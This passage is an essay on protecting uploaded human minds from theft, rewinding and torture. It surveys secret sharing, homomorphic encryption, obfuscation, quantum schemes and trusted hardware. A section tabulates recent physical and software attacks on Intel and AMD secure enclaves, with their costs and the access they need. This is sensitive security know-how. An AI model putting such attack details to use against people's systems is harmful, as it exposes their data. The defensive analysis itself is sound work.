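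Surrogate goals are a special case of the safe Pareto improvements that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) describe in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*. They ask whether people who send representatives to bargain for them could give new instructions that leave everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would have bargained. In the threat case, the target gives in exactly as often as before and the threatener uses the same resources. The only change is that a refused threat leads to burnt money instead of torture. In the 2021 version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that finding such improvements can be NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case.

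*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates the idea with the game of Chicken. Each player can dare or swerve, and if both dare, they crash. Each may expect the other to swerve, so they can't agree on what settlement would be fair. In this version, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 points and the second none. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives him more.

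Before playing, they agree that their moves will only be signals, and that they will then act as follows:

| Signals | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement | What the players actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a crash and otherwise both swerve |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes and first pays him 3 |
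| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes and first pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes and first pays him 4 |

Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before and should play the same way. Neither ends up worse off, whatever they would have done, and they never have to agree on who would have won.

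*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to computer programs that bargain with each other. The programs first compute the outcome they would have reached by default. If it is wasteful for both, they replace it with one that is better for both, in a step called renegotiation.

This is more promising for AI systems that can inspect each other's code than for a father on the phone with kidnappers. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume the players can make binding commitments, and criminals who can't prove they have deleted a file will also struggle to prove they will never run it. Even if the officials agreed to burn money instead of hurting Oren, and burned it in front of Eli, they would still have the copy.

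## Encryption of stored scans and of running minds

The officials in the story could torture Oren because they could run the file they had stolen. If the company had encrypted the file and kept the key somewhere else, the officials would have had a petabyte or more of unreadable data, which they could not have used to threaten his father.

An archive's software encrypts a scan by picking a random key, usually 256 bits long, and using it to scramble the data with a cipher such as AES, the standard that protects most stored data today. The same key unscrambles the data. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

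A thief would therefore go after the key. The scan takes nine days to copy over a fast link, but the key is only 32 bytes and fits on a sticky note. If the archive lost the key, nobody could ever wake the woman in the scan.

### Splitting the key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for protecting a key against both theft and loss. It divides the key among several trustees so that a minimum number of them can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. With three trustees and a minimum of two, each trustee holds one point on a straight line that encodes the key, and any two points are enough to determine the line.

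Suppose the key is 42 (a real one is much longer). The software does its arithmetic modulo 97, which means that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97. It picks a random slope, say 30, and computes points on the line

f(x) = 42 + 30x (mod 97)

The woman's sister gets f(1) = 72, her lawyer gets f(2) = 102 − 97 = 5, and a hospital gets f(3) = 132 − 97 = 35. The software then erases the key and the slope. To recover the key, the sister and the lawyer first find the slope by subtracting the sister's share from the lawyer's, which gives 5 − 72 = −67, or 30 modulo 97. They then subtract the slope from the sister's share to get the key, 72 − 30 = 42. Any other pair can also recover the key. The sister alone can't narrow it down, because each of the 97 possible keys has exactly one slope that would give her 72.

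That proof doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard, so no faster computer or cleverer algorithm can weaken it. But a patient thief can still collect enough shares to recover the secret. Suppose, as before, that he has a 1% chance each year of robbing any given trustee, independently of the others. Over a century he has about a 70% chance of collecting two of the three shares, compared with a 63% chance of robbing a single archive.

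The trustees can prevent this by refreshing their shares every year. They add a second random line that passes through zero, say 11x, and erase the old shares. The new ones are 83, 27 and 68, and the key is still 42. A thief who stole 72 from the sister last year and steals 27 from the lawyer this year will compute the wrong key, 20. He has to rob two trustees in the same year, and his chance of doing that in a century is about 3%.

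### Copies that outlast their encryption

A thief who copies an encrypted scan can keep it until somebody breaks the encryption. The archive can later re-encrypt its own copy with a stronger cipher, but that doesn't protect the stolen one. Security specialists call this "store now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Most intercepted messages will be worthless in fifty years, but whoever decrypts a scan after that time can still wake the person and question or hurt her.

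On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. They also say the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

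The companies name no algorithms and don't mention ciphers like AES. They recommend a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, which mainly replaces public-key methods, the ones that let two parties who have never met agree on a secret. The weaknesses are therefore probably in public-key methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) does describe an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher, but the attack doesn't affect any system in use.

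If public-key methods are weak but AES is not, a stored scan is safest when its key has never crossed a network. If a clinic sent the key to an archive over the internet in 2026, a thief who recorded the exchange and copied the scan could recover the key by breaking the public-key encryption, without having to break AES. Splitting the key among trustees who carry their shares home on paper prevents this attack because there is no network exchange to record.

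The woman also can't count on the new attacks staying secret. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point is hard to dispute.

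One precaution is to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that a thief has to break all of them. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, recommends this for systems in general. Another is to apply Shamir's method to the scan itself as well as to its key. Each trustee's share would be as large as the whole scan, so three shares of a one-petabyte scan would take up three petabytes. A thief with a single share could never recover the scan, even with a thousand years of new discoveries. Tripling the cost of storage seems worthwhile for something that has to stay secret that long.

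### Computing on encrypted data

All of this protects a scan only while nobody runs it, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt a program before running it. Homomorphic encryption lets the host compute on the encrypted data directly. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), a newsletter by a layman who wants to prevent "hell simulations", illustrates this with addition. If you encrypt 4 and 5, add the encrypted numbers and decrypt the result, you get 9.

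A toy scheme that can also multiply works like this:

1. The owner chooses a secret key, 1,009.
2. To encrypt 3, she adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of the key: 3 + 20 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,086. To encrypt 2, she does the same with different random choices: 2 + 10 + 5 × 1,009 = 5,057.
3. The host sees only 7,086 and 5,057. He adds them to get 12,143 and multiplies them to get 35,833,902.
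4. The owner divides each result by 1,009, keeps the remainder and reads its last digit. The first remainder is 35, so the sum is 5. The second is 276, so the product is 6.

The random multiples of 10 are noise that makes the key harder to work out, but the noise grows with each multiplication. The remainders started at 23 and 12 and reached 276 after one multiplication. If the host multiplies by 5,057 again, the remainder should be 3,312, but that is larger than the key. The owner gets 285 instead and reads a 5, although the correct last digit of 3 × 2 × 2 is 2.

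Craig Gentry found a way round this in 2009. The owner gives the host an encrypted copy of her key, and the host uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new encrypted version of the same number with less noise, so the host can keep computing for as long as he likes. The procedure also takes up much of the running time.

Simulated neurons are hard to run under encryption. Any program can be built from encrypted additions and multiplications, but a model neuron fires when its charge crosses a threshold, and checking a threshold takes many of these operations. A normal simulator can save work by skipping silent neurons, while an encrypted one has to update every neuron because the encryption hides which ones are silent. The wiring also needs to be hidden, because much of what a person remembers is presumably in the pattern of connections. If the program lists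 openly which neuron connects to which, the host has the person's connectome. To hide it, the program would have to route every signal through encrypted switches, adding dozens of operations for each synapse.

Homomorphic programs typically run thousands to hundreds of thousands of times more slowly than unencrypted ones on ordinary processors. Special chips are narrowing the gap. In early 2026 Intel demonstrated one called Heracles that ran homomorphic operations up to about 5,000 times as fast as one of its server processors. Both chips were running encrypted operations, however, so the figure doesn't show how Heracles compares with a chip running unencrypted ones. An unencrypted emulation would also run on much faster hardware than a server processor.

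In *Secure homes for digital people* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that the slowdown from encryption will eventually be a factor of 100 to 1,000. On a computer that could run the unencrypted mind at normal speed, one experienced day would then take between three months and three years. At a factor of 10,000, it would take 27 years. This would at least prevent anyone from putting the mind through many years of torture in a few hours.

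### How long homomorphic encryption will stay secure

The security of homomorphic encryption depends on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors, or LWE, as Smart notes in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. The attacker must find a secret from many equations involving it, each slightly wrong by a random amount. NIST's main post-quantum standards depend on versions of the same problem. Cryptographers often describe it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure to run faster.

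On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure and is separate from the weaknesses in the joint statement. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said the result had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two of the standards. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of those standards, so no conceivable machine could carry out the attack.

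That estimate is less reassuring for encrypted minds. CIRG explains that the attack becomes more effective as the degree, or size, of each structured component increases. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, while many homomorphic schemes use a single component with a degree in the tens of thousands. The attack would still need a large quantum computer, and nobody has shown that it would be practical against these schemes.

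Unstructured lattices remain a safer choice. Anthropic found no better attack on them, and CIRG treats its other results as evidence in their favour. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson expects cryptographers to fall back on them and asks why NIST didn't accept the larger keys in the first place. Giving up the structure would make an uploaded mind run even more slowly, but the added security is worth the slowdown because a host may keep copies of her encrypted states for a century.

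### What the host can still do

Homomorphic encryption would defeat the journalist's captor. He could rewind her and ask for the passphrase 500 times, but he could never read an answer. He also couldn't decode her silent speech. Nor could he search for an edit that made her loyal, because he couldn't tell which copies had passed the test.

Encryption would not stop an attacker from copying a mind's encrypted state, halting it, deleting it, or restoring an earlier state and running it again. If encrypted minds can feel, each rerun would put the uploaded person through the same hours again.

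The host could also interfere with her mind without being able to read it. In the toy scheme, a host who doubles 7,086 also doubles the hidden 3 without knowing what it is. A commenter on a post about encrypted minds pointed out that anyone can alter a homomorphic computation without the decryption key. If the program's layout shows which encrypted numbers belong to the brain's pain pathways, a host could increase all of them. He couldn't see the result, but he might not need to see it to threaten her family.

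Encryption also doesn't stop the host from choosing what the uploaded person experiences. *Cryptographic life*, an essay about encrypted programs that strangers run, assumes that the operator can encrypt new inputs with a public key. Often he doesn't need one. In the toy scheme, 7 is already a valid encryption of 7, because dividing it by 1,009 leaves a remainder of 7. Standard lattice schemes have the same property, so a host could put her in a simulated prison cell as easily as in a simulated garden.

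Before decrypting anything, the woman's friends could require the host to prove that he had run the right program on the right inputs. Cryptographers know how to construct such proofs, though they require extra computation. This would catch a host who tried to pass off tampered results as her own words, but not one who tormented a second copy and never asked anyone to decrypt the results.

### Who holds the key

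An encrypted mind can't talk to anyone without outside help, because everything she says leaves the computer encrypted. Memorising the key doesn't help her, since she can't send it out unencrypted. Somebody outside has to decrypt her words, and the same key decrypts her memories. If that person also obtains her encrypted state, he has all the powers of an ordinary host.

*Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, a 2017 mailing-list post by Jason Resch, avoids the problem by leaving out conversation. Resch imagines encrypting his own brain state, having someone else compute a year of its activity, and decrypting the result himself. He never gives anyone the key, but the encrypted mind hears from no one during that year. If the computation ran 10,000 times slower than real time, the mind's friends would also have to wait 10,000 years for it to finish.

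An uploaded woman with no biological original to look after the key could divide it among trustees. Existing methods let trustees decrypt a message jointly without ever putting the whole key together. But they would have to do this for every sentence, and they couldn't tell from the encrypted data whether the host had sent them a sentence or part of her memory. Before each decryption, they would need proof that the data was something she had chosen to say.

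The trustees would also have to be careful about how they react to data from the host. With many homomorphic schemes, a host who sends doctored data and watches which items the trustees accept can gradually work out the key.

### Whether an encrypted mind is conscious

In his talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, which he asked people not to take seriously, Aaronson imagined a computer running a homomorphically encrypted simulation of your brain, with the only key in another galaxy. To everyone here, the computer would seem to be turning random strings into other random strings. He asked whether it would still be producing your consciousness.

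Jessica Taylor (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that a homomorphically encrypted brain emulation would probably be conscious. She assumes that a computer running a brain emulation can be conscious. Suppose a company encrypts its emulated workers, keeps the key in the same room, and decrypts the reports they write, some of which are about consciousness. It would be odd to say that nobody had experienced the work. With the key at hand, encryption is only another layer of translation between the program and the machine.

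Next, somebody moves the key further away, one centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year away. It is hard to believe that any one of these moves ends the workers' experience. Finally, somebody destroys the key. If that ended the workers' consciousness, their experience would depend on a distant event that changed nothing in their computer. So Taylor concludes that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if no key to it exists.

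Resch's example supports her. If the encrypted year involved no experience, the person who wakes at the end remembers a year that nobody lived through.

Taylor also argues that an encrypted mind knows what it is experiencing, but that nobody could efficiently work this out from a complete description of the computer, even with a quantum computer. She thinks that either minds go beyond what is real, or reality contains more computing power or more information than physics describes. A commenter replied that the same might be true of a rainbow. The state of the atmosphere determines how the rainbow looks, even if calculating its appearance from every particle would be hopelessly slow, and nobody infers that rainbows go beyond physics. This reply seems right, since a fact can be physical and still be very hard to work out.

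The objection does not affect her earlier argument, which is the one that matters for an abused mind. People who think consciousness needs living neurons will reject her first assumption. Functionalists such as Chalmers would find it harder to disagree, because encryption preserves much of the causal organisation they care about. Each encrypted number still changes in response to the encrypted numbers for the neurons that feed into it. Without the key, an outsider cannot recognise the pattern. One commenter noted that he couldn't even tell whether the brain was in a similar state at two different moments.

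If Taylor is right, encryption can hide victims as well as protect people. An inspector who finds encrypted data on a server can't tell whether it contains a mind or, if it does, whether that mind is suffering. If the key is gone, he can only leave the computer running or switch it off, with no way to learn which is kinder.

### Hiding the key inside the program

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can learn anything from its code. An obfuscated program could contain the key, so the woman would not have to depend on trustees. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can hide everything about every program. They suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

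In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to do this for all programs, under assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for years. One of these assumptions concerns elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer would break it. Anyone who kept a copy of a mind protected by their construction could therefore break the protection once they had access to such a computer.

Christiano uses obfuscation to design a virtual home that an uploaded person controls. The host has an obfuscated program, the controller, and an encrypted saved state of the person and her home. To run her, he gives the controller that state and a new input, such as a message from a friend. The controller then

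1. checks that the state carries its own digital signature, and stops if anyone has altered it;
2. decrypts the state and computes what happens next;
3. encrypts and signs the new state;
4. returns the new state to the host, along with anything she has decided to say.

Inside the home, she decides what to hear and see. If a visitor becomes unpleasant, she can leave for a room he can't enter, and she can pause herself for as long as she likes.

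| What the host wants to do | Homomorphic encryption alone | Obfuscated controller |
|---|---|---|
| Read her thoughts | No | No |
| Edit her | Only blindly | No |
| Choose what she experiences | Yes, without seeing the effect | Only what she lets in |
| Question her repeatedly from one saved state | Only if the key holder decrypts her answers | Yes |
| Copy, pause or delete her | Yes | Yes |

Christiano estimates that obfuscation would slow computation by a factor of around ten billion, so simulating one day of an uploaded person's life would take 27 million years. He would therefore obfuscate only the controller and protect the brain simulation with homomorphic encryption or other methods that need less computation. He wouldn't be surprised if this cut the total slowdown to a factor of two, but he also finds a factor of 10,000 quite plausible. Even if this works, he expects it to remain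 too expensive for most digital people.

The home's software must also be free of serious bugs, because an attacker can try trillions of malicious inputs until one makes it leak her code. Since the controller lets her speak, it also becomes possible again to question her repeatedly from a saved state. Christiano accepts that no software on an ordinary computer can prevent this. The host can erase any record the software keeps of past runs by restoring the whole machine to an earlier state.

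### Programs that run only once

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum described one-time programs, which work for a single input and then become useless. The maker scrambles the program so that each bit of the input needs a code, one for a 0 and another for a 1. For each bit, a small device stores both codes, reveals the one the user asks for, and destroys the other. The three proved the scheme secure under standard cryptographic assumptions, if the devices work as intended. Software can't replace the devices, because a user could copy it before the first run.

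A whole brain would not fit into such a program. Each scrambled logic gate takes up about 32 bytes, and the user can't reuse it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that emulating a brain's spiking neurons takes 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, one experienced day would need around three million exabytes, even if every operation took only one gate.

Christiano would use similar devices to protect the controller instead, so that the number needed doesn't depend on the size of the brain. Each device holds two secrets and reveals only one. Before each step, the host gives the controller the new input and the serial numbers of 100 fresh devices for the following step. The controller turns these into a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret the host takes from one of the current devices. If the host tried to repeat the step with a different input, the string would be different,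 and he would need at least one secret that its device had already destroyed.

If she received one input every second, this would use up 8.6 million devices a day. At one input an hour she would need only 2,400, but conversation would be more like exchanging letters. A tamper-resistant chip with a counter would do the same job without using up devices.

None of these devices stops an exact repeat. A host who has recorded the secrets can restore the old state and give her the same inputs again, and the controller will accept them. He learns nothing new, since he can't ask her a different question. But if every run counts as a separate experience, as Bostrom argues, he can make her go through the same painful hour as often as he wants.

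### Quantum keys and proof of deletion

Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no machine can copy every unknown quantum state. A scan is ordinary data, so the theorem doesn't protect it directly. Aaronson proposed in 2009 that a software maker could add a quantum state that the program needs to run. A customer could then use the program but not make another working copy.

Quantum copy-protection can't protect a program that a user can reconstruct by watching what it does. In 2020 Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa proved, under assumptions that include the hardness of the learning with errors (LWE) problem, that it also fails for some programs that nobody can reconstruct this way. Cryptographers have had more success with narrow tasks, such as designing quantum decryption keys that one person can't turn into two working keys, assuming that obfuscation can withstand quantum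 computers.

The woman could encrypt her scan with such a key. A thief could copy the encrypted scan, which would be stored on ordinary disks, but not the key. The protection would end the first time somebody used the key to decrypt the scan on an ordinary computer, since that person could then copy the readable version. The keeper would also have to preserve the key's delicate quantum state for as long as she wanted to be able to wake up.

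Christiano suggests connecting the obfuscated controller to a small quantum computer that holds a secret nobody can copy. At each step the controller makes this computer change the secret irreversibly, so that the host can't go back and try another input. He thinks this has at least an 85% chance of working, though an expert would still have to complete the design. A host who had copied the upload before she set up the secret could set up a new secret for each copy. A quantum computer large enough to run her entire home could also defeat the scheme.

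Certified deletion lets someone who holds encrypted data prove that he has destroyed it. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed how in 2020. The sender stores the message in quantum particles, each prepared in one of two ways, and keeps secret which is which. To delete the message, the holder measures every particle in a way that ruins the ones carrying it, and he sends back the results. The sender knows what results the other particles should have given, so she can check that he did it. After that, the holder can't recover the message even if he later gets the key. Their proof relies on quantum mechanics and doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard.

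It wouldn't help Eli, because the officials had a readable copy of his son. It would suit a woman who wants to move her encrypted scan between archives without leaving a copy behind. But she would need at least one particle for every bit, or 8 × 10^15 for a petabyte, and the archive would have to keep them all intact for decades.

She could instead store only the scan's 256-bit key this way, which would take far fewer particles. The old archive could then prove that it could no longer get the key. But the encrypted petabyte would still be on its disks, and anyone who copied it could read the scan if AES were ever broken.

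## Secure hardware and self-custody

Homomorphic encryption might slow an uploaded mind down a thousandfold or more. A trusted execution environment is a much faster way to hide a running program from the computer's owner. It is an area of a processor, together with the memory it uses, that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Intel sells two versions, SGX and TDX, and AMD sells one called SEV-SNP. Cloud companies rent them to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data.

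### How the processor hides a program

Suppose a hosting company is about to run the woman whose scan the clinic stored, and her sister holds the key to the scan. The protection has three parts:

1. Memory encryption. The processor creates a key that stays inside the chip. It encrypts whatever it writes to the protected memory and decrypts it when reading it back. It also keeps all other software, including the host's operating system, out of that memory.
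2. Attestation, which is proof to outsiders of what is running. When the emulation software starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the code and signs a report containing it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the signing key comes from a secret held in the machine, and that the chip's maker issues certificates vouching for it. The sister checks the certificate, compares the fingerprint with that of software she trusts, and only then sends the key to the scan.
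3. Sealed storage. To save the woman's state to disk, the processor encrypts it with a key that depends on both the chip's secret and the program's fingerprint. Only the same program on the same chip can open the file.

If all of this worked, the host couldn't read the woman's thoughts or edit her, and she would run at close to full speed, but he could still switch her off. According to Google's security review of TDX, the design doesn't guarantee that a program will keep running, because the host can refuse to run it.

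She would also need many of these processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that server versions protect up to about a terabyte of memory. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a model of spiking neurons would need ten petabytes. At a terabyte per server, that would fill 10,000 servers, and her sister would have to check every one.

### Attacks on the hardware since 2025

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that require attaching a small device to a server's memory. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium built Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and then TEE.fail. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a cheaper device that works on current servers. The same month, XCA's *Mior* (2026) showed that a host could break AMD's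 protection without touching the machine.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of parts | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP, on older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Physical access | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation, on DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation, and secrets inside SEV-SNP, on current DDR5 memory |
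| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the host's software | $159 | TDX memory and attestation on DDR5; it also affects SGX and SEV-SNP |
| Mior | Control of the host's software | None | SEV-SNP memory and attestation |

Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000. A host already has the necessary software access because he installed the operating system himself. The attacks are also quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted an attestation key in under 45 minutes, and Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) puts TEE.fail at three minutes.

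Forged attestation is a bigger danger to the woman than leaked memory. Anyone with a stolen attestation key can sign a report for a program that runs with no protection. An attacker doesn't have to get into the host's building, because he can take an attestation key from a genuine server he has bought. The sister would then see a valid report and send the key she holds to a captor. Chuang and colleagues showed that forged reports work against services in use, including one that handles millions of dollars a month for the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

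A victim may also not notice the attack. In DDRop, researchers copied a protected machine's memory in readable form and then restored the original data, so the machine kept running with no sign of tampering (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

Two more attacks on AMD processors need only software. *SKYFALL* leaks data from protected machines to whoever controls the host's software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the root secret behind the attestation keys from a processor model called Milan.

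Intel and AMD both issued software fixes for BadRAM, the KU Leuven team's 2024 attack. But Intel (2025), in *TEE.fail*, repeated its position that it does not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind, and AMD (2025), in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, announced that it plans no fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change how current chips encrypt memory. As of 2026, Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic to wait for new hardware that solves the problem.

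That position is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud provider to control physical access to the servers, but it doesn't help someone whose main worry is the provider. DDRop requires brief physical access, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to get it. The host, a thief or the state could therefore each get the access needed.

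Sakurai proposes a way to prove who manages a machine. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and a customer checks the identifier along with the usual report. An attacker's own server would fail this check. The check adds only about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme for its chips, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies.

Such a check may also help with a flaw covered in SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). Attestation proves what software is running but not which machine the customer has reached, so an attacker can divert the connection to a compromised server after the customer has checked a good one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this diversion.

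Such certificates protect the woman from thieves, provided she trusts the organisation that signs them. Sakurai's design lets any organisation sign, so uploaded people could set up their own signing organisation.

### Why rewinding is a separate problem

Even flawless hardware of this kind would let a host restore an uploaded person to an earlier state. On Friday, the host could load the sealed file saved on Monday instead of Thursday's. The processor would open Monday's file because the same program sealed it on the same chip, and the encryption verifies that a file is genuine without showing whether it is the latest.

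The usual remedy is a counter that can only go up. Each time the software saves her state, it raises the counter by one and puts the new number in the file. If Monday's file contains 41 and the counter stands at 45, the software will not start. The software can also prevent forking by raising the counter at every start, so that nobody can start the same file twice.

A power cut makes this dangerous. If the software raises the counter and the power fails before it saves a matching file, no valid file exists and she cannot be restored. If it saves first and then raises the counter, the host can cut the power on purpose and run the last stretch again. Memoir, a 2011 design by Bryan Parno and colleagues, handles crashes by recording each input in protected memory before the program acts on it. After a crash, the host can repeat only the input that the program was already processing, so exact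 repeats remain possible, as with Christiano's one-use devices.

Counters also have practical limits. Sinisa Matetic and colleagues reported in 2017 that Intel's counters took up to a quarter of a second to update and wore out after about a million updates. A mind that saved its state every second would use up such a counter in 12 days. One that saved every hour could use it for over a century, but the host could then rewind the mind by up to an hour, which is six weeks of experience at 1,000 times human speed.

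Matetic's team proposed ROTE, in which machines in a group keep count for one another. An update takes a couple of milliseconds, and an attacker has to reset every machine in the group to turn the count back. This offers little protection if one host owns all the machines. It would be much stronger if the machines were spread across five independent hosts, although each update would then have to cross a network.

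None of these counters covers a running mind's memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted server memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, in which an old entry looks as valid as a new one. DDRop exploits this by making new entries disappear, and Battering RAM could replay old ones, according to The Hacker News (2025). SGX on older personal computers prevented replay but covered only 512 megabytes, and Intel dropped the protection from its server chips so that SGX could cover a terabyte. Nobody has used such attacks to rewind an entire running machine, but a host who could return even part of a brain to an earlier state might be able to keep the uploaded person from remembering a conversation.

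### Owning the machine

Self-custody means that an uploaded mind controls her own keys, her saved states and the hardware she runs on. This removes the host, who would otherwise have full power over her, but somebody still owns the building and supplies the electricity. If she rents data-centre space for her own servers, the landlord's technicians can reach them, and DDRop requires only brief physical access.

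A computer able to run a brain in real time would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at today's prices, so the first uploaded people will probably live on machines that belong to companies or governments. Groups of uploads might later buy hardware together. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulated people to trust copies of themselves more than people now trust their families, which would make an upload's own copies the natural co-owners. But a captor who found out what persuades one copy could use it on all the others. A group that included a few people with different fears and loyalties would be safer.

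Speed would help her guard the machine. If a sensor detected someone opening the cabinet and she ran at 1,000 times human speed, a three-minute attack would give her 50 hours to think. She couldn't move to another machine in those three minutes, since copying a petabyte over a fast link takes nine days, but she could alert her friends, lock down the machine or erase herself. If she ran at the speed of the Fudan simulation, the same attack would give her a second and a half to think.

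She should not memorise the key to her own saved states, because every stolen copy of her would know it too. Trustees in different countries could hold shares of the key, so that no single government could seize enough shares to rebuild it. In the earlier example, any two of three trustees could rebuild the key, the trustees refreshed their shares every year, and a thief had about a 3% chance of getting the key in a century. If each trustee also has a separate 1% chance per year of losing a share, she has about the same chance of losing the key permanently. Requiring three of five trustees cuts both risks to about 0.1%.

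Those figures hold only if nobody goes after the trustees as a group. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. A trustee who can hand over a share at once is worth kidnapping. The trustees could wait a week before acting on a request and let any one of them cancel it, which would give the police time to find a kidnapped colleague. The delay would also hold up a rescue after a fire.

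### Erasing a mind to keep it from a thief

Banks store the keys for card payments in sealed modules. A mesh of fine wires surrounds the electronics, sensors monitor temperature and voltage, and the module erases its keys if it detects signs of tampering. IBM's 4758, a module of this type, earned the highest rating under the US government's security standard in 1998. Three years later, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from one without opening the case, by sending it permitted commands in an unexpected combination.

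An uploaded mind could keep her key in such a module. Erasing the key's 32 bytes takes almost no time, and without them her encrypted states would be useless to a thief. The key would have to stay inside the module, because erasing it from ordinary memory means overwriting it, and DDRop makes writes disappear.

The servers wouldn't fit into a module, so she would have to put sensors around the whole room. If 2% of 10,000 servers fail each year, a technician has to open the room about four times a week to repair them, and the sensors must distinguish a technician from a thief every time. A single false alarm could kill her if she had no backup, and even a 0.1% chance of one each year adds up to almost 10% over a century.

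Erasing a copy that a thief has already taken is much harder. The mechanism that wipes Oren in the story about his father would probably fail in reality, because a file can't make a computer carry out an instruction. The thief controls the software that runs the file, so he could remove the instruction or make a second copy before starting the first.

Trustees could better protect an uploaded person by withholding permission to run a stolen copy. If each saved state has its own key, and starting it requires fresh help from the trustees, they can destroy their shares of the stolen state's key as soon as they hear of the theft. The thief then cannot read the data, wherever he has hidden it, and the person's other backups still work. But the trustees have to learn of the theft before the thief persuades them to help, and they can do nothing about a copy he has already decrypted.

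If someone managed to erase a running copy, they would kill a person who might prefer to wait for rescue. The woman could leave instructions for this, but her copy might disagree with them after a year in captivity, and nobody could ask it without the captor's permission.

### Lost keys, repairs and backups

People who hold their own cryptographic keys can lose access to them. Stefan Thomas, a programmer in San Francisco, forgot the password to an encrypted drive holding the keys to 7,002 bitcoins. The drive allowed ten guesses before locking permanently, and by 2021 he had used eight. In 2023 a company called Unciphered announced that it had found a way around the limit on drives of that model, which suggests that a drive can lock out its owner and still be vulnerable to experts.

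Hardware also ages faster than its owner would. Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel will stop building SGX into its processors after the coming Diamond Rapids generation and support existing machines only into the early 2030s. Anything sealed to one of those chips becomes unreadable when the chip fails, so an upload who hoped to live for centuries would have to move to new hardware repeatedly. Each move would expose her, since her old machine would have to release her state to a new one. Running slowly would cut her costs, but Hanson notes that even slow-running retired emulations can last only as long as the civilisation around them stays stable. An upload who owned her computer outright would depend on that stability too.

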